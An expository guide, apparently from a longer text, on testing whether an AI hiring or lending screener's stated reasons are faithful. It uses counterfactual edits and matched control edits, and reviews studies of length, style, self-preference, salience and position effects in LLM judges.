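$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{z} \left|P(z \mid \text{improved copy}) - P(z \mid \text{original})\right|$$

Here *z* runs over the possible answers. Suppose the tester asks the model many times how old the analyst is. With the original, it answers "under 30" 80% of the time and "30 or over" 20% of the time. With the improved copy, those figures are 60% and 40%. The distance is half of 0.2 + 0.2, which is 0.2. In small samples, chance alone makes the distance greater than zero, so the tester should also measure the distance between two batches of answers about the original.

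A large distance is a warning, but it doesn't show that the inference affected the verdict. The nine models Chen and Xiao tested could often identify an applicant's ethnic or cultural background from descriptions of activities and interests. With the faintest clues, the success rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models. But any common effect on suitability scores was under 0.13 points out of 100.

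### Holding other facts fixed

Some facts have to change along with the strength. Raising the borrower's income from $58,000 to $64,000 lowers their debt payments from 30% of income to 27%, so leaving the percentage at 30% would contradict the new income. Other facts only tend to change with the strength. People with higher grades tend to win more prizes, but the analyst can have a 3.7 average without winning any. For this test, the tester should change whatever follows by arithmetic or logic and hold the rest fixed.

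The alternative is to let the change carry through to everything it would normally influence. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *LIBERTy*, which introduces a benchmark for methods that estimate how much each feature of a text influences a model. One of the benchmark's three datasets consists of personal statements by job applicants.

The applicants come from a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that each calculate one feature from the features that influence it and a random term. In this one, gender, race and age influence education. Age and education influence work experience and socioeconomic status. These features in turn influence volunteering and certificates, and an applicant's overall quality depends on education, experience, volunteering and certificates. Two of the equations are:

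$$W = \text{round}(0.5A + 0.3E + \varepsilon_W) \qquad Q = \text{round}\big(0.3(E + V + C + W) + \varepsilon_Q\big)$$

*W* is experience, *A* age group, *E* education, *V* volunteering, *C* certificates and *Q* quality, all coded as small whole numbers, and each *ε* is a random term. *W* and *Q* can't go below 0 or above 2.

Consider an applicant aged 33 to 44 with a bachelor's degree (*E* = 1), and suppose we change the degree to a doctorate (*E* = 3). With 0.2 as the random term for experience and average values for the other random terms, the equations give these results:

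| Feature | Original | Only education changes | Change carries through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Bachelor's | Doctorate | Doctorate |
| Experience | 6–10 years | 6–10 years | 11–25 years |
| Socioeconomic status | Medium | Medium | High |
| Volunteering | No | No | Yes |
| Certificates | No | No | Yes |
| Quality | Potential hire | Potential hire | Recommended |

Adding only the doctorate raises the quality sum from 0.6 to 1.2. Both round to 1, which means "potential hire". When the rest of the application is also changed to reflect the doctorate, the sum reaches 2.1 and the applicant becomes "recommended".

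The last column shows how this applicant would have turned out with a doctorate, given the assumptions of the causal model. Citing the degree as a strength only means that the degree helped this application as it stands. If the verdict got worse after the full set of changes, the employer could blame the volunteering or the extra years of work, which isn't possible when the other facts are held fixed.

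Letting changes carry through doesn't guarantee a believable applicant either. Changes pass only from causes to effects. Age influences experience in this model, so giving a 27-year-old 15 years' experience doesn't change her age. The model also gives people with doctorates more work experience at the same age, although years of study usually leave less time for work. Toker and colleagues acknowledge that their equations simplify reality, but argue that this doesn't matter for comparing explanation methods. It would matter to someone editing a real application.

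### How LIBERTy turns the features into text

GPT-4o writes each statement from the list of features, a template based on a real personal statement, and a short invented persona. To produce the changed version, the researchers set one feature to a new value, recalculate the features that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the whole statement again. They keep the random terms, template and persona the same. They also set the temperature to zero, which is meant to remove chance variation from the wording.

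The effect of a change is the difference it makes to the probabilities that a screening model gives to each quality rating. If they go from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the effect is −0.1, −0.1 and +0.2. Toker and colleagues compare explanation methods with these effects using two measures:

- *Error distance* measures how far a method's estimate is from the actual effect, by averaging three ways of comparing lists of numbers. Zero is perfect.
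- *Order-faithfulness* measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on the probability of a rating. One is perfect.

A method can be order-faithful and still get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose a doctorate raises the chance of the top rating by 0.3 and a certificate lowers it by 0.1. A method that estimates +0.3 and +0.1 ranks the two effects correctly but gets the certificate's direction wrong.

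For the personal statements, the researchers compared 998 pairs of texts across five screening models. The best method was to find other applicants' statements that already had the new value and were otherwise similar. It had an error distance of 0.35 and an order-faithfulness of 0.72. Having Gemini 1.5 Pro edit the original statement scored 0.52 on both. With GPT-4o as the screener, though, the edited statements had the lowest error of any method, at 0.43. Methods score well by matching effects that include knock-on changes, so the scores don't show how well an edit isolates a single strength.

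The researchers also added up the absolute changes in GPT-4o's probabilities, for a total that can range from 0 to 2. Work experience had the largest effect, at 0.73, followed by education at 0.68, race at 0.42 and gender at 0.21. These totals have no direction, so they can't show whether more experience helped.

The figure for race is also hard to interpret because, in this causal model, changing an applicant's race can change her education, and through it her experience and certificates. A screener that ignored race could still react to those differences. The total effect of education can likewise include the effects of changes in experience and certificates, which is another reason to hold other facts fixed when testing a rationale.

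### When a language model writes the edit

Editing hundreds of applications by hand is slow, so researchers often give the job to a language model. Matton and colleagues used a model to list the facts in each question, suggest other values for them, and change one fact while keeping everything else the same. Their approach assumes that each fact can change independently, which is reasonable for swapping two applicants' genders but less so for adding years of experience.

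They also had the model remove facts. Removing a fact is a poor substitute for improving it, because a reader may assume a missing grade was bad.

A model that rewrites freely tends to change too much. In one of LIBERTy's published examples, GPT-4o wrote two statements for a 41-year-old marketing specialist with nine years' experience. The two feature lists differed only in socioeconomic status, which rose from low to medium. But in the second statement, the applicant had also led teams and increased client engagement, and the first statement's line about persevering despite a poor background was gone. If a screener preferred one of these applicants, we couldn't tell whether social background was the reason.

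A model can also leave out facts it was supposed to include. Human readers found only 84.7% of the intended facts in LIBERTy's personal statements, even counting those they could infer. If the improved strength is missing from the application, the improvement can't affect the verdict.

More detailed instructions help somewhat. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts for Gemini's edits, with three small screening models. Telling Gemini to change one feature and leave the rest alone gave an error distance of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49. A prompt called "Fix All" improved these to 0.54 and 0.58, and did better on both measures than the prompt the researchers describe as the best. Despite its name, the published wording of "Fix All" allows changes to related features, so its better scores are not evidence that holding everything else fixed helps.

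Using the model only for suggestions is safer when testing one stated reason. The model can propose five warmer versions of a sentence in the reference, and the tester can choose one and paste it into an otherwise unchanged file.

### Checking the edit before using it

An edit is ready when it passes these five checks:

1. Only the intended fact has changed, along with anything that has to change with it. A program that compares two files will list every difference, and the tester should be able to justify each one.
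2. The new copy contains no contradictions. Search the whole file for the old value, because the cover letter may mention a 3.4 average, or the manager may refer to the analyst's "four years with us". Then check that the dates still fit together.
3. The values are plausible for this applicant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) offers a useful model for invented applicants. Its researchers followed an established procedure for building résumés and took the names of schools and employers from databases matched to each job's area and industry.
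4. The strength appears in the text that the screener receives. Some systems may pass on only part of a file, so a new grade in an attached transcript might never reach the model. To check, give the model the same input in a separate session and ask for the applicant's grade average.
5. A second reader agrees on the direction without knowing which copy is the original. Ask them what else seems different too, and revise the edit if they notice an unintended difference that could count against the improved copy.

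## How length, style and salience change verdicts by themselves

Suppose the tester strengthens the analyst's reference by adding the line "She is the most careful person in my team." The line counts in her favour, but it also makes the file longer and draws attention to the reference. Either side effect could change her score, whatever the screener makes of her carefulness, and the tester sees only the total:

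$$\text{change in score} = \text{effect of the strength} + \text{effect of the presentation}$$

If the screener takes off 2 points for the praise but adds 3 for the longer text, the analyst's score rises from 74 to 75, and the effect of length hides a wrong-way change. If the screener instead adds 2 points for the praise and takes off 3 for the extra length, her score falls to 73, which looks like a wrong-way change even though the praise itself raised her score.

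Even a small presentation effect can change the verdict by itself if the strength counts for very little, as experience above the minimum did for the freelancers on Malt.

### Rewriting résumés without changing the facts

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how much presentation matters when the facts stay the same. They took 17 occupations from O*NET, a US database of jobs and the skills they need, and invented six candidates for each: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They wrote each of these 102 profiles as a résumé with bullet points, then rewrote it in four ways:

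- **Verbosity** added redundant summary language around the same facts.
- **Structure** turned the bullet points into paragraphs.
- **AI polish** made the tone smoother and more fluent without adding skills.
- **Layout** imitated the damage that can occur when software extracts text from a document, such as lines in the wrong order.

A program then rejected any résumé that omitted a required fact, listed a skill that the profile didn't support, or revealed the candidate's level. Of the 510 résumés, 505 passed.

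Six small open models scored each résumé separately against the job's requirements. The researchers then compared the scores of candidates for the same job. *Validity* is how often the candidate with the stronger profile got the higher score. The *flip rate* is how often the outcome for a pair changed when the researchers replaced both résumés with versions rewritten in the same way.

| Model | Validity | Flip rate |
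|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the best at ordering candidates, but rewriting still reversed 29.6% of its decisions. Of the kinds of rewrite tested on Qwen2.5-7B, layout damage changed 47.2% of decisions, AI polish 40.4%, structure 38.0% and verbosity 25.2%.

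Because both candidates got the same kind of rewrite, an effect equal for everyone would cancel out. If polishing raised two candidates from 74 and 72 to 77 and 75, the first would still be ahead. The order changes only if polishing helps one résumé more than the other, for example by taking them to 75 and 76. A tester therefore can't measure the effect of polished prose once and subtract it from every applicant's score. In the analyst's test, only one copy changes, so an effect that all résumés share would also affect the comparison.

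The flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show whether polished prose tends to raise or lower scores. It also includes flips that correct a wrong decision and changes from a tie to a narrow lead. Chen and Xiao don't report how many decisions change when a model scores the same résumés twice, so chance may account for some of the flips.

Their evidence is also limited to synthetic résumés and to models with at most eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. They treat the breakdown for Qwen2.5-7B as an illustration, because that model was not clearly better at ranking candidates than simple word-matching programs. Those programs had flip rates of only 4% to 5%, but the rewrites kept, by design, many of the phrases that the programs match.

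Prompt format also affected the flip rate. When the researchers switched from plain prompts to each model's own chat format, the rate fell from 35.7% to 29.6% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 36.3% to 45.6% for Gemma-2-2B. A tester who doesn't use the employer's exact format may therefore measure a different presentation effect from the one applicants face.

### Length

Longer text usually contains more information, so a model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. It may also learn to treat padding as a fault. People seem to favour longer answers, and models can favour them more strongly. When people and models judged spoken dialogue for *MTalk-Bench* (2025), the bias towards longer answers was 12.9% for people and 17.3% for models.

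Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested length with the content held fixed. Five models compared 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so the right verdict was always a tie. Soumik measured the preference for length as the share of pairs in which a model preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A second set of pairs compared plain prose with the same content in *markdown*, a simple way of marking headings, lists and bold type.

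| Model | Preference for longer text | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The same padding could therefore hide a wrong-way change with Llama and create a false one with Claude. The evidence for Claude is weaker, since −0.12 is a margin of only six pairs out of 50. When Soumik cut answers off so that they were incomplete, all five models preferred the complete version in at least 88% of pairs, so Claude didn't simply prefer short answers.

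In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They correlated the difference in length between two chatbot answers with the model's verdict, and every correlation was below 0.011. The correlation was 0.0011 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models in which Soumik found the strongest preference for length.

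These studies probably disagree because they measured different things. In the answers that Norman and colleagues used, length varied along with accuracy, relevance and other aspects of quality, which could mask a preference for length itself. Soumik changed the length and kept the content. An improving edit is more like Soumik's pairs, because the rest of the application stays the same, so the lack of a correlation in Norman and colleagues' study is only weak evidence that added length won't affect the verdict.

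Whether longer résumés do better or worse seems to depend on the output format. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 4,100 résumés for jobs in Singapore. When the models scored résumés one at a time, every model scored longer résumés slightly lower, and the correlation between length and score averaged −0.109. When the models compared two résumés, the average correlation was −0.020 and the direction varied by model, from −0.198 for GPT-5.2 to +0.118 for Gemini 3 Pro. The longer résumés also had different contents, such as other hobbies, so length alone may not explain these small correlations.

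The content of the extra words also matters. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) added text to 545 student answers in a test of personal and professional skills. A system built on GPT-5 models scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Text added to the answer | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 62 | 3.09 |
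| A restatement of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 | 3.28 |
| A second copy of the whole answer | 107 | 2.82 |

Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but barely changed the score, while repeating the answer lowered it by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The stock phrase raised the score a little, perhaps because it contained some relevant content. In the analyst's case, repetition is therefore the kind of padding most likely to produce a false wrong-way change. If her manager has already praised her accuracy, a second sentence making the same point may hurt her application more than it helps.

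Adding a nine-word line to a full application is a much smaller change than tripling the length of an answer, so its effect is probably smaller too. Changing 3.4 to 3.7 avoids the problem because it leaves the length the same.

### Style and fluency

A model may take tidy formatting or smooth prose as evidence of a capable applicant. It may also find relevant facts more easily in one layout than another. Soumik found that formatting had larger effects than length for four of the five models. Two people judged 30 of the pairs to check whether markdown was easier to read. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the models and 53% for GPT-4o.

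With most of these models, putting the analyst's new grade in bold, or moving it from a paragraph into a list, could hide a wrong-way change in the verdict. Removing formatting from the improved copy could produce a false one. The new text should therefore have the same formatting as the text it replaces.

The evidence on fluency is more mixed. Walsh and Ivan had a model reword the students' answers at different reading levels. Lowering the average reading level from US grade 10.5 to grade 4.7 reduced the average score only from 3.11 to 3.00. Random errors in up to 30% of the characters, enough to make a sentence barely legible, left the average score between 2.98 and 3.21.

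This seems to conflict with Chen and Xiao's result, where polishing the résumés changed 40.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions, but the two systems were very different. In Walsh and Ivan's system, a model looked for specified behaviours, such as suggesting ways to resolve a conflict, and a regression turned these into a score. Its developers designed it to ignore writing quality, though Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test. A general-purpose model that gives an overall score has no such structure to limit the effect of style. The studies also used different measures, and rewriting can reverse many close decisions while hardly changing the average score.

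### When the screener's own model writes the edit

A tester may use the model under test to write the edit, but models tend to favour their own prose. Xu, Li and Jiang studied this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was in wide use. Nine models each read the résumés without their opening summaries and wrote new summaries of 30 to 80 words. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

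The researchers defined *self-preference* as the percentage of choices for the model's own summary minus the percentage for the human-written one. GPT-4o scored 97.6 points, so it chose its own summary almost 99% of the time.

Better writing could explain some of this gap. Xu and colleagues therefore used a regression to adjust for features such as length, vocabulary, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. After this adjustment, the larger models still had self-preferences of 67 to 82 points. At 82 points, a model would choose its own summary over a human one of similar measured quality about 91% of the time. Mistral-7B's self-preference was 28 points, and the smallest model had none.

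No list of features captures everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked 18 people to judge summaries by three of the models. Each model consistently chose its own summary even when the human judges had preferred the human-written one.

To see how this could affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, each entered twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the screener's model. The model picked four of the ten entries. A fair screener would pick two of each kind on average. They report that candidates who used the screener's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting, and smallest in agriculture and the car trade.

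In a separate check, the design closest to an improving edit, the models polished the human summaries instead of writing new ones, with instructions to keep every fact and claim the same. After adjustment for quality, self-preference in the large models was still about 47 to 69 points. If the screener's model rewrites the analyst's reference to make it warmer, her score could therefore rise because of the prose even if the screener penalises the warmer praise, which would hide a wrong-way change.

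Many applicants now use language models to write their applications. If the analyst wrote hers with the screener's model and the tester rewrites a passage by hand, the improved copy loses some of the style that the screener scores higher. That loss could lower her score even though the screener gives weight to the added strength.

Switching to a different model doesn't guarantee a neutral edit. After the same adjustment, GPT-4o favoured the polished summaries by DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3 70B over its own, by 21 and 25 points respectively. The apparent self-preference may therefore be partly a general preference for AI-written prose.

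Xu and colleagues suggest that models favour their own text because they can recognise it. In support of this, telling models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written each summary cut self-preference from 82 points to 61 in GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 in LLaMA 3.3 70B. An employer could add that instruction to its screener, but a tester who added it only for the test would be testing a different screener.

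These figures don't show how many points a score would change. The models had to choose between two short texts about the same person and couldn't declare a tie, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every choice. In a full application, the model would also have the grades, jobs and dates to consider. Even so, self-preference is another reason to use the model only for suggestions.

### Salience

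An edit can also change how much weight the screener gives to facts that were already there. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models short scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. When asked, Qwen3.5-27B could nearly always identify the more reliable source, but swapping the two track records changed its choices by only 1.0 percentage point.

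The researchers then repeated the relevant facts in plain prose, without adding new ones, and the effect of swapping the records rose to 25.6 points. In Qwen3.6-27B it rose from 4.6 to 13.6 points, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B showed no such change. Adding the same facts in a structured layout had a much bigger effect than adding irrelevant text of the same length, so length doesn't explain the increases in the larger models.

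If a screener works in a similar way, drawing attention to a strength can lower a score even when that strength has improved and nothing else has changed. For example, this could happen with an analyst's reference if the screener takes a weighted average of marks for her grades, experience and reference, and the reference is her weakest point.

| | Grades | Experience | Reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
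| Original marks | 9 | 8 | 5 | |
| Original weights | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Improved marks | 9 | 8 | 6 | |
| Weights after the edit | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 7.5 |

Her reference is now better, but it is still below her average and counts for twice as much, so it pulls the average down. If it had been her best point, the extra weight would have raised the average and could have hidden a penalty. Whether such a shift in attention counts against the rationale is a separate question.

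A small label can strongly affect a verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled one of two answers as dating from 2025 and the other from 1950, then swapped the labels. The swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 30 percentage points on factual questions and 16 on creative writing, and a Gemini model's by 16 and 4 points. Both models favoured the answer with the newer date. Giving the analyst an extra year of experience moves her graduation only from 2022 to 2021, but this also makes her degree look older.

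Praise from another person can also strongly influence a verdict. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that a reader's endorsement pulled choices towards the endorsed text for every model and task. A reference is legitimate evidence in an application, so some effect is reasonable. But a warmer letter might raise the score just because it sounds like an endorsement, even if the screener gives no credit for the specific quality the manager praises.

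Sometimes an addition gets too little attention. In one résumé pair that Castleman and colleagues tested, the stronger candidate's summary had an extra sentence about technical curiosity, yet six of nine decisions did not favour her. An edit like this would tend to produce ties rather than changes in the wrong direction.

### Position and irrelevant sentences

Language models often use information at the start and end of a text more than information in the middle. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the advantage of the start partly to how these models process text, with each word depending only on the words before it. When the researchers trained other kinds of model to recall lists, a network that also worked strictly in order remembered the first items almost perfectly, while T5, which reads its input in both directions, showed no preference for the start. The paper links the advantage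 of the end to training tasks that depend on recent information.

The effect of order varies widely between models in both direction and size. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of conflicting reports, Qwen3.5-27B's choices moved by 43.7 points one way and InternVL3.5-14B's by 39.4 points the other. The effect was 13.8 points for GPT-5.4, 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.2 for GPT-6 Sol. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) also found effects in both directions, from −11.4 to +55.6 points, when correct and conflicting text swapped places.

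These studies used direct contradictions, which make order especially important. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, most of the models were almost always right once a trusted record resolved the contradiction. Applications contain few contradictions, but a borderline application has evidence on both sides, and order could affect which side a model gives more weight.

Changing a number in a letter doesn't move it, but an added line may end up last or push other facts towards the middle. The tester should therefore place the new line next to the statement it strengthens and leave the opening and closing sentences unchanged.

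Irrelevant text can also change the effect of order. In *Same evidence, different judgments*, meaningless filler between two pieces of evidence increased the order effect in five of six combinations of model and task. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to their scenarios, the order effect fell in two models, including a drop from 41.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B, but rose in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Placement may explain part of the disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues didn't put the text between the two reports.

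Tan and colleagues added a section of seemingly irrelevant details (languages, clubs, volunteering and hobbies) to one of two identical résumés, and had models choose the stronger candidate or declare a tie. With ties counted as half a win, the longer résumé won about 56% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the type of job and the ethnic group that the details suggested. Some of the details could be relevant, since a robotics club suggests technical interest.

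In a smaller experiment, the only change was an added line listing the candidate's languages, for jobs whose descriptions didn't require a particular language. With GPT-5 mini, the copy with the extra line won between 76% and 89% of comparisons, depending on the languages. With Mistral Small, it won about half. A screener that behaves like GPT-5 mini could prefer the analyst's improved copy mainly because it has an extra line, and the test would then miss a penalty for the strength that line describes.

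## Control edits that separate the strength from its wording

A tester can measure these side effects with a second edit that has the same effects but adds no strength. If adding 45 words of praise lowers the analyst's score, the tester also tries adding 45 words about something else.

Early tests of stated reasons often skipped this step. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into a text to change a model's answer, then checked whether its explanation mentioned them. They acknowledged that an insertion might change the answer by shifting the model's focus to other parts of the text, but they expected this to be rare and left it for later work. For comparison, they inserted random adjectives or adverbs, one at a time. With up to 16 attempts per text, these changed the answer in 34% to 52% of cases, depending on the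 model and task. Some of the random words will have changed the text's meaning, but the figures are too high to assume that stray words have no effect.

### An irrelevant passage of the same length

Suppose the tester strengthens the analyst's reference by inserting a 45-word passage just before "I recommend her warmly." The control edit inserts an irrelevant passage of the same length in the same place.

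| Edit | Inserted text |
|---|---|
| Stronger reference | She is the most careful person in my team. Last spring she found an error in our sales forecast that three colleagues had missed, and she corrected it before the report went to the board. I have given her our most demanding projects since then. |
| Irrelevant passage | Our company supplies garden tools to shops across the region. It opened in 1998 with one warehouse and now has three, and the analysts work in an office beside the largest of them. Most of its customers are small family businesses that order in spring. |

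The original application scores 74 and the version with the praise scores 70, which looks like a wrong-way change of four points. But the version with the irrelevant passage scores 69. Adding 45 words in that place costs the analyst five points even when the words have nothing to do with her, and the praise did one point better than that:

$$\text{effect of content} = (\text{improved} - \text{original}) - (\text{control} - \text{original}) = \text{improved} - \text{control}$$

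If the irrelevant passage had scored 74 instead, the same subtraction would have left the fall of four points intact.

| | Control scores 69 | Control scores 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 | 74 |
| Stronger reference | 70 | 70 |
| Raw change | −4 | −4 |
| Change from adding any text | −5 | 0 |
| Change owed to content | 70 − 69 = +1 | 70 − 74 = −4 |

The control can also show that praise had an effect in the wrong direction, even when the raw score rose. If an application scores 74 unedited, 75 with the praise added, and 77 with an irrelevant passage about garden tools added instead, the praise raised the score by one point but did two points worse than the irrelevant passage.

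Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, used matched controls of this kind in question answering. A model had answered questions wrongly because some of the passages it needed were missing, and adding them corrected 32.8% of the wrong answers. In a separate sample, the correction rate was 22.3 percentage points higher with the needed passages than with irrelevant passages of the same length in the same positions. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the content, but because the samples differ, the gap between the two figures isn't an exact measure of the effect of adding any text at all.

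The irrelevant passage needs some care because it may itself help or hurt the application. In Chen and Xiao's résumé experiment on applicants' backgrounds, models compared résumés with an "Additional Information" section to copies without it. When the models had to pick one, they chose résumés with a neutral section 64.8% of the time, but when they could declare a tie, seven of the nine models did so in at least 94% of pairs.

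Unrelated facts may also count against a candidate. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined a model's reasoning about résumés for an IT job and found that sentences about such facts, such as a candidate being bilingual, pushed the model towards rejection. Those sentences were in the model's reasoning, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if a tester added the same facts to a résumé.

A tester should therefore use neutral content that a real reference might include, such as what the company does. Writing two irrelevant passages on different subjects also helps. If one scores 69 and the other 74, the subject affects the score, and neither score is a safe baseline.

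### When the effects don't add up

The subtraction is valid only if the penalty for 45 extra words is the same whether they praise the analyst or describe a warehouse. But the screener might take off three points for the length of the warehouse passage and two more because it is irrelevant. Only the three points for length would apply to the praise, so the fair comparison would be with 71 instead of 69, and the effect of the content would be −1 instead of +1.

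Another possibility is that the extra text changes how the screener treats the praise. The tester can check for this by combining a short edit with the irrelevant passage, which takes four versions:

| Wording of the reference | No extra text | Irrelevant passage added |
|---|---|---|
| "a good analyst" | 74 | 69 |
| "an outstanding analyst" | 76 | 66 |

The stronger word adds two points by itself, and the passage takes off five. If these effects added up, the version with both would score 71. Du uses a standard formula for the discrepancy, which statisticians call the *interaction*:

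$$\text{interaction} = S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{word}} - S_{\text{passage}} + S_{\text{neither}} = 66 - 76 - 69 + 74 = -5$$

The interaction is so large that praise helps in a short letter and hurts in a long one. The tester should report both results and give more weight to the result for the letter most like the one the analyst sent.

The effects of two edits can also add up on average but not in every case. Du combined adding missing passages with deleting unhelpful ones, and found no clear interaction on average in a check on 180 questions. But in the main sample of 1,190 wrong answers, 89 became right only when the model received both edits. A rationale is about one applicant, so the tester should look for an interaction in that applicant's scores.

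Additivity also fails at the ends of a scale. If the borrower's screener accepts his original application every time, a higher income can't raise the acceptance rate, but a distracting passage can still lower it.

### The same sentence in another place

To test whether the effect depends on position, the tester could put the added praise near the start of the manager's letter instead of at the end. If the score falls only when the praise comes at the end, its content can't be the whole explanation. Testing the irrelevant passage in each place as well gives a two-by-two design, which separates the effect of content from the effect of position.

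Rastogi used this design to test reasons that models gave for ruling out an option. The models were fairly small and answered encyclopaedia questions rather than making hiring or lending decisions. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B chose from six options with short profiles to answer which of two films had the director who died later. It picked *Nootrukku Nooru* and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death.

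Rastogi then added a sentence giving a year of death, copied from another option's profile with the film's name changed. The sentence was false, but the model's only stated objection had been that the information was missing. As controls, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and also added both sentences to the profile of an option the model had never mentioned.

| Added sentence | In the profile of the option the model ruled out | In the profile of an option it never mentioned |
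|---|---|---|
| The missing fact | Model switches to the edited option | Model keeps its choice |
| An irrelevant sentence | Model keeps its choice | Model keeps its choice |

In this example, the model switched options only when the missing fact was added to the one it had criticized, as its explanation would suggest.

Before asking the models again, Rastogi ran eight automatic checks on each set of edits:

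1. The profile lacked the fact before the edit and contained it afterwards. About 32% of the models' specific complaints were wrong on this point, because the profile already had the fact.
2. The irrelevant sentence changed only the profile of the ruled-out option and didn't supply the missing fact.
3. The two sentences differed in length by no more than 20%.
4. No new date put a birth on or after a death.
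5. Neither sentence contained another option's full title.
6. The profile of the correct answer stayed the same.
7. The question, the titles and the order of the options stayed the same.
8. At the unmentioned option, both sentences went into the same profile, and the irrelevant one didn't supply the fact.

Rastogi also repeated every question with nothing changed, and the models gave the same choice all 1,264 times.

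Two of the checks were weaker than they look. The length check could never fail, because the program had already searched for the sentence closest in length. The title check missed partial names, so 28.0% of the missing-fact sentences mentioned another option, compared with 4.3% of the irrelevant ones.

Rastogi ran the experiment three times and compared how often each edit moved the model to the edited option. In this table, "25 to 7" means that only the missing fact did so in 25 questions, and only the irrelevant sentence did so in 7. The odds ratio is one number divided by the other.

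| Run | Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, both at the ruled-out option | Irrelevant sentence at the ruled-out option against the unmentioned one |
|---|---|---|
| A: three models, four options | 25 to 7 (odds ratio 3.57) | 19 to 9 (2.11) |
| B: three other models, four options | 10 to 6 (1.67) | 11 to 9 (1.22) |
| C: the models from run A, six options | 32 to 15 (2.13) | 36 to 9 (4.00) |

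The odds ratio of 3.57 is evidence that the content of the missing fact mattered in run A, and the finding held when Rastogi left out any one of the models. The effect was small in absolute terms. In roughly 350 of about 380 usable questions in run A, the two sentences had the same result, usually no switch.

The result did not replicate in run B, where a split of 10 to 6 could easily be chance. There were too few switches to tell whether the effect was absent or just hard to detect. Run B also tested a narrow range of models, since all three were Qwen models or derived from them. In run C the difference was again in the expected direction, but it was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

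The strongest result came from run C and was unrelated to the missing fact. In 36 questions, an irrelevant sentence moved the choice only when it was added to the ruled-out option, compared with 9 questions where it did so only when added to the unmentioned one. The ruled-out option was often the runner-up and started with about twice the probability of the unmentioned option, so a smaller increase may have been enough for the models to choose it. This explanation is uncertain because, on this comparison, the models' probabilities for the edited options moved in the opposite direction from their choices.

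For a screener, this suggests that the control edit should be made in the same application and the same place as the improving edit. An edit may more easily change the decision, in either direction, for an applicant near the cut-off than for one far above it, so a tester shouldn't reuse a control result from another applicant.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to write a fair control. In the film example, the irrelevant sentence absurdly described *The Hole in the Wall* as the 39th season of a Chilean league. The missing-fact sentences generally read more naturally. When Rastogi looked only at the third of questions whose two sentences were most alike in fluency, the odds ratio in run A fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. Fluency may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of content.

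### Rewording that changes no fact

Another control replaces some words with synonyms. If the improving edit changes "a good analyst" to "an outstanding analyst", the control could change "I can rely on her figures" to "I can depend on her figures". If both edits lower the applicant's score by three points, the fall probably has little to do with the stronger praise.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much this comparison can change a conclusion. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender should not have mattered, a model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence in each question, it changed its answer in 14.1%, and the difference between the two figures is small enough to be chance. Without the rewording test, the first result would have looked like gender bias. In a larger model the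 figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

The rewording has to change about as much text as the edit does. A small Llama model changed 6% of its answers about whether a patient could manage at home when Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the patient's description, and 14% when they reworded 60%. They therefore gave a language model up to 50 tries to write a rewording that matched the share of text each edit changed. For a one-word edit, the matching rewording changed a "somewhat intense" ache to a "fairly intense" one.

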